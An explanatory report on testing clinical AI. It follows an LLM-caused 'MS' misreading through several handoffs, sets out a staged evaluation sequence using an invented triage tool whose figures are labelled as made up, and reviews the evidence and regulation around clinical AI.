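| 13:00 | An emergency doctor sees a woman of 72 with a fever and a urinary infection. The woman has mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, which the doctor types as "MS". | MS |
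| 15:00 | An LLM drafts the note for the ward. The doctor deletes an appointment it has invented, misses the wrong expansion and signs. | Multiple sclerosis |
| 15:30 | First handoff. The ward doctor reads the note. Urinary infections are common in people with multiple sclerosis, so everything fits, and he copies the history into his own note. | Multiple sclerosis, in two doctors' notes |
| 21:00 | Second handoff. An LLM summarises the two notes for the night doctor. | Known multiple sclerosis |
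| 02:00 | The woman's blood pressure falls. The night doctor quickly gives her a litre of fluid, a common treatment in severe infection. Her narrowed valve can't keep up, and fluid backs up into her lungs. | |

An edit count would show that the emergency doctor had reviewed the draft at 15:00. A score such as SCALE would probably rate the 21:00 summary highly, because it agrees with both of its source notes. By then the error looks better supported than it did at the start, because two doctors appear to have confirmed it. The letters "MS", which might have raised doubts, no longer appear in any document the night doctor is likely to open.

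The best chance to stop the error was probably at 15:30. If the two doctors had spoken and the ward doctor had repeated the history back, the emergency doctor would have heard "multiple sclerosis" and corrected him. She might also have told him to be cautious with fluids, which the note didn't mention. If doctors caught 27% of wrong expansions when reviewing a draft, and each receiver, who knows the patient less well, caught 10%, then 59% of these errors would get past all three doctors. If reading the history back raised the first receiver's catch rate to 50%, 33% would.

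Software could also help by leaving an abbreviation as the doctor typed it whenever it has more than one likely meaning. Golchini and colleagues suggest linking each statement to the passage it came from, and in this case the link would have led the ward doctor to "MS". But he would still have had to click on it in the middle of a shift to check a history that seemed to make sense. No link could have led him to the advice about fluids, because the emergency doctor never wrote it down.

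## How to test a clinical AI system before and during use

A hospital could find out in advance how often an error like "multiple sclerosis" gets past three doctors, but only by testing the software together with the people and handoffs around it. Drug developers already test in stages, starting with small safety studies and moving on to large trials. Medicine has no agreed sequence for testing AI, but recent proposals are similar. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, Rudzicz (2026) ranks evidence on six levels, from exam-style benchmarks at the bottom to live trials and monitored use at the top. He complains that people argue as if evidence at the bottom two levels already implied the top one.

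The table sets out a sequence of seven stages, with measures that suit fast work.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark screening | Which models are too weak to consider | How well the others would work in this hospital | Accuracy with findings missing or late; dangerous omissions |
| Local retrospective validation | Accuracy on the hospital's own past patients | Whether the data arrive in time on a live shift | Sensitivity before staff acted; expected alerts per clinician-hour |
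| Silent trial | Accuracy, timing and reliability on live patients | What staff would do with the output | Minutes gained over staff; alerts in the busiest hours; downtime |
| Simulation with planned interruptions and wrong outputs | How staff behave when the software is wrong | How often it is wrong in practice | Planted errors missed on review; facts lost at handoff |
| Small live evaluation | Whether staff use it, and any common problems | Rare harms | Time to action; use by hour of shift |
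| Randomised or stepped rollout | Whether care improves | Whether the benefit lasts | Time to treatment; harm, including to other patients |
| Monitoring | Whether results are getting worse | What would have happened without the system | The same measures every week; audits of unflagged patients |

An invented tool, WaitWatch, illustrates the stages. It is an LLM that rereads every patient's record in an emergency waiting room every 15 minutes. If it finds a possible emergency that triage missed, it alerts a nurse and drafts a two-line summary, which the nurse checks and passes to a doctor. Of the 150 patients who wait each day, three have an emergency that triage missed. All the figures for WaitWatch are made up.

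### Stored cases and old records

WaitWatch's developer tests three models on 500 written cases, half of them emergencies. The models score 92%, 90% and 84%. With 500 cases, chance could easily produce a gap of two points but not one of eight, so the developer drops the third model and keeps the other two. Only 2% of patients in the real waiting room have a missed emergency, so a much smaller share of the models' flags will be correct there than on the written cases, as with the Copenhagen calls.

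The summaries are harder to score because they have no single correct wording. Developers increasingly use a second LLM as a judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of eight judge designs in which the judges detected added or altered content well but were little better than chance at detecting removed facts. In another study it cites, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A developer who keeps whichever version the judge scores highest may therefore end up with more omissions, which doctors also find hard to catch. Detection of omissions partly recovered when the judge had to check each source fact against the note separately, so WaitWatch's developer has its judge do this. Nurses also read a random sample of the summaries that passed.

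The hospital then runs the best model on a year of its own records, which cover 54,750 waiting patients and 1,095 missed emergencies. Sensitivity is 80%. Yang and colleagues advise hospitals to check where each input came from and whether staff had already recognised the problem. When the hospital limits the model to what was in the record before staff first acted, sensitivity falls to 60%, with a specificity of 95%. The hospital can therefore expect WaitWatch to flag about nine patients a day, and about one in five of those flags will be correct.

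### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs an AI system on live patients without showing its output to staff. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals run too few silent trials and use them too narrowly. Besides measuring accuracy, a hospital can use a silent trial to choose a threshold, check performance for different groups of patients and find out whether the system fits the workflow. McCradden and colleagues have set up an international group, CANAIRI, to develop guidance.

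WaitWatch runs silently for eight weeks and flags 101 of the 168 patients who have a missed emergency. For 40 of the 101, the alert would have appeared after a nurse had gone to the patient, often because someone had measured the vital signs on time but typed them in late. The retrospective test could not reveal this delay because the stored records gave the time of measurement. An alert could have helped the other 61 patients, or 36% of the 168, and would have come an average of an hour before staff acted.

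The trial also shows that WaitWatch produces too many alerts, 27 a day, because it keeps flagging the same patients. Two nurses cover the waiting room, so the average is 0.6 alerts per nurse-hour, but 40% of the alerts come between 6 and 10 p.m., when the rate is 1.4. The developer changes the software to repeat an alert only when a new measurement is worse. This cuts the total to 12 a day and keeps all 61 useful alerts.

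A silent trial can't measure lives saved because nobody acts on the output. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring something that is closer to the output and associated with the outcome of interest, such as the hour gained here. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what they will do if they notice an alert about a deteriorating patient whom nobody has seen. If they step in, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, but few people would defend doing nothing.

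### A simulated shift with planted errors

Twenty-four nurses each work two half-hour sessions in a simulated waiting room, one with WaitWatch and one without. Colleagues interrupt them three times per session, close to the rate for doctors in teaching hospitals. As in joint activity testing, the software fails in some of the cases. In each WaitWatch session, the software gives no alert for one very ill patient, expands an abbreviation wrongly in one summary and leaves a blood thinner out of another.

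| Measure | With WaitWatch | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse goes to the very ill patient who gets no alert | 14 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Nurse corrects the wrong expansion | 15 of 24 | – |
| Nurse restores the missing blood thinner | 7 of 24 | – |
| Doctor knows about the blood thinner after the handoff | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

With so few nurses, chance could explain the first difference. But several nurses say afterwards that a green tick on the screen beside patients without an alert reassured them. The developer removes the tick and uses ordinary software instead of the LLM to copy the list of medicines from the record. A new group of nurses then repeats the test. A benchmark of the model alone would not have included the tick or the doctor receiving the handoff.

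### The first weeks of live use

The DECIDE-AI guideline applies to the next stage, when staff first use the system on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, they compare this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials. The stage has four aims: to show that the system is useful on a small scale, to check its safety, to study how people work with it, and to prepare for a larger trial.

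The DECIDE-AI guideline has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which includes describing the intended patients and users and where the system fits into care. The guideline covers what researchers should report but prescribes no study design. Researchers can follow it fully and still find that the system they tested is dangerous.

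WaitWatch is live for four weeks and produces 336 alerts. Nurses reach 65% of the patients within ten minutes of an alert. This share falls from 74% in the first four hours of a 12-hour shift to 52% in the last four, but it hardly changes from week to week. Nurses take a median of six minutes to reach the patient, who then waits another 40 minutes for a doctor. The hospital had been trying to get nurses to patients faster, but the wait for a doctor is much longer, so it now arranges with the senior doctors for worried nurses to phone them directly.

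Nobody detects any harm among the 4,200 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,400, or about 39 patients a year in this department.

### How many patients a trial needs

The hospital can use the earlier stages to estimate realistically what a trial could find. Useful alerts are possible for 36% of missed emergencies, and nurses respond promptly to 65% of alerts, so about 24% of these patients should get help sooner. If they each get help an hour sooner, the average wait for all missed emergencies falls by 14 minutes. Suppose that two in every 1,000 waiting patients die, all from missed emergencies, and that getting help an hour sooner saves half of the patients who would otherwise have died. Deaths would then fall by 12%, from 2.0 to 1.76 per 1,000.

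For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many patients:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared. For an average such as waiting time, the formula is *n* = 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)², where *d* is the difference and *s* is the standard deviation, assumed here to be 70 minutes. The table assumes eight hospitals of the same size.

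| What the trial tries to detect | Total needed | Time to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths halved, from 2.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 | 47,000 patients | 39 days |
| Deaths reduced from 2.0 to 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.02 million patients | 2.3 years |
| Wait for a doctor 14 minutes shorter | 785 missed emergencies | 33 days |

The top row assumes that WaitWatch halves deaths, which it can't do because it could help at most 36% of the patients at risk. The Copenhagen researchers made a similar mistake when they planned to detect a bigger improvement than their alerts could have produced. The hospitals therefore choose waiting time as the main outcome and count deaths as a safety check. They include every missed emergency, whether or not WaitWatch flagged it.

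The trial randomises hospitals rather than patients, because nurses who saw alerts for only half the people in a room might become more watchful about the other half too. Each week, a computer randomly selects which hospitals have WaitWatch switched on. The alternative is a stepped rollout, in which all the hospitals start without WaitWatch and switch it on in random order. Patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so either design needs more patients than the table shows, perhaps 50% more. The trial should also measure how long new arrivals wait for triage, because responding to 12 alerts a day, at five minutes each, takes an hour of nursing time.

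### When to switch it off

Monitoring is the least developed stage. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies on testing or overseeing clinical AI after development, and few of those monitored a system in live use. They conclude that monitoring leads to action more readily when someone has already decided how to respond to a bad result. Abou Mrad and colleagues want hospitals to set criteria in advance for reversing a change, and Rudzicz wants the same for retiring a system. Without such criteria, the people who bought the software will decide whether a month of bad results matters.

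WaitWatch normally produces 84 alerts a week, about 17 of them correct. The hospital decides to switch it off for review after any week with fewer than 10 correct alerts. If nothing has changed, this will happen by chance about once a year. If the share of correct alerts has halved, the rule will detect it in two weeks out of three. A higher threshold would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms, and staff might learn to ignore those as well.

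Counting correct alerts does not show how many emergencies WaitWatch misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, but in this waiting room fewer than 1% of unflagged patients have an emergency. A nurse who reviewed 50 records a week would find one missed emergency about every two or three weeks. The hospital also needs to check whether WaitWatch flagged the patients who later went to intensive care. This check is quicker, but it can't replace the random sample because it leaves out patients whom doctors sent home and another hospital then admitted.

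### What benchmarks are good for

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the first stage. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, would use benchmarks only to find candidate models, never to justify deployment. They point out that many models with top scores have failed at related clinical tasks, while some with modest scores have helped patients. The conference version of *Position* makes only the milder claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness.

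If models with modest benchmark scores have helped patients, a hospital that uses benchmarks as a filter may reject a useful system. WaitWatch's developer was probably right to drop a model that scored eight points lower, but no one will find out whether that was the right decision.

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short document that lists the test's assumptions. For the benchmark in Bean's study, the card records that doctors wrote the cases, that each case was complete, that the model answered once and that its answer counted as the final decision. A hospital then marks which assumptions hold for its own use. In the Bean example, five of the six answers on the card were wrong or only partly right for patients using a chatbot.

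The card is the start of a staged evaluation with five steps:

1. Compare the card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real conversations.
3. Measure how far performance drops on them, and improve the model if necessary.
4. Rank the assumptions about what people will do with the output.
5. Test the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials.

Raman and colleagues traced about half of the gap in Bean's study to assumptions of the kind tested in step 5. They also describe a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred the notes they wrote with an LLM's help, but got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The LLM would have scored well on a benchmark based on the health workers' opinions.

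Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Their last step also allows deployment once performance in use is close to the benchmark score, which is reassuring only if that score was good enough.

Other researchers put more effort into improving the tests. In *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa and colleagues (2025) checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. They regard licensing exams, which were designed for people, as proxies for readiness, much as a college entrance exam is a proxy for success at college. A model can pass a licensing exam without the other abilities that a human candidate usually has.

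An audit of 53 medical benchmarks, cited in *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), found that 94% did not test whether small changes disrupted the model's performance, 96% did not test how it handles uncertainty, and 92% did not address the possibility that it had seen the questions in training. The audit, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), provides a checklist for fixing such flaws. Gu and colleagues also recommend against averaging different kinds of tasks into one score, so that a hospital can see how a model does on the kind of work the hospital has planned for it.

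Desikan and colleagues work for an AI company, and developers have an interest in a test they can run without hospitals. However, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, say in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that benchmarks are a necessary starting point but insufficient for validating real-world performance. They combine benchmarks with LLM judges and expert review, followed by silent trials, pilots or staged rollouts.

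### Models that change faster than trials

The most practical objection to this kind of testing is that a model may be replaced before its trial ends. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) observes in a report with the American Medical Association that many systems in the research literature no longer reflect what is in use. A trial of WaitWatch's effect on deaths would take more than two years, and the developer might change the model several times in that time.

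For rare harms, the objection is largely right. No hospital can run a million-patient trial for every update, so hospitals have to rely mostly on monitoring to detect these harms. But the trial of waiting times would need only a month or two, and it mostly tests the alert, the nurse's response and the phone call to the doctor, which can stay the same when the model changes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues would base the evidence required for an update on its possible harm, the number of patients affected and how easily the hospital can undo it. For a small, low-risk update, they accept a blinded comparison with the old version on cases kept hidden from the developer, followed by a monitored rollout. Those cases are no longer a fair test once their results guide further changes. A broad change that is risky and hard to reverse still needs a study in real use.

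By this standard, WaitWatch's developer could correct a misspelt drug name after an afternoon of tests. A new model that flags twice as many patients should go through the silent trial and the simulation again, even if it is more accurate, because nurses may respond to it differently.

Raman and colleagues add that checking the assumptions about conversations takes only a few samples, and each confirmed assumption simplifies later tests. Rudzicz argues that careful rollout is faster in the end, because a failed launch causes a backlash and forces everyone to start again. That is plausible for hospitals, but a company racing its competitors may disagree.

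Clinical AI can be tested in randomised trials. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviews 86 of them, of which 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome. Rudzicz, who cites the same review, notes that most took place at a single centre and that unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished. Many of the 86 trials tested software for reading medical images, and such software changes less often than an LLM.

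### How much testing has taken place

Randomised trials of LLMs are still very rare. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those (0.4% of all the studies) were prospective randomised trials. Another 1,857 studies used simulated scenarios, and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size below 30.

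The reported figures for emergency medicine are better. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 with information on evaluation, 8 (40%) had tested a system live or prospectively, 7 had relied only on old records and 1 had used simulation. The 40% probably overstates the share among all emergency AI research, because the review looked specifically for studies about putting AI into practice. Studies also didn't need a comparison group to count as "live or prospective". Successful adoption was more consistently associated with a good fit to the records system and workflow, and with clinicians' involvement, than with the algorithm's performance alone.

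Even among AI devices on the market, few have been tested for their effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) counted every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher for such testing to be common.

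### What regulators require

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the FDA recommends prospective trials but doesn't require them, even for high-risk technologies.

In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria on January 6, 2026.

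Lawyers describe the consequences for emergency software differently. National Law Review reports that the FDA no longer lists time-critical decision-making as a reason for failing the third criterion. The law firm AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* advises that software for time-critical decisions is still a regulated device because clinicians in a hurry may rely on it too much. Both could be right if time pressure now counts against the software under the independent-review criterion instead. A nurse with ten minutes to reach a patient has little time to check why WaitWatch flagged that patient, so its developer would be wise to ask the FDA before assuming it is exempt.

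The UK has no dedicated AI law. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

In the EU, makers of medical software must carry out a clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used to triage emergency patients and rank emergency calls. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.
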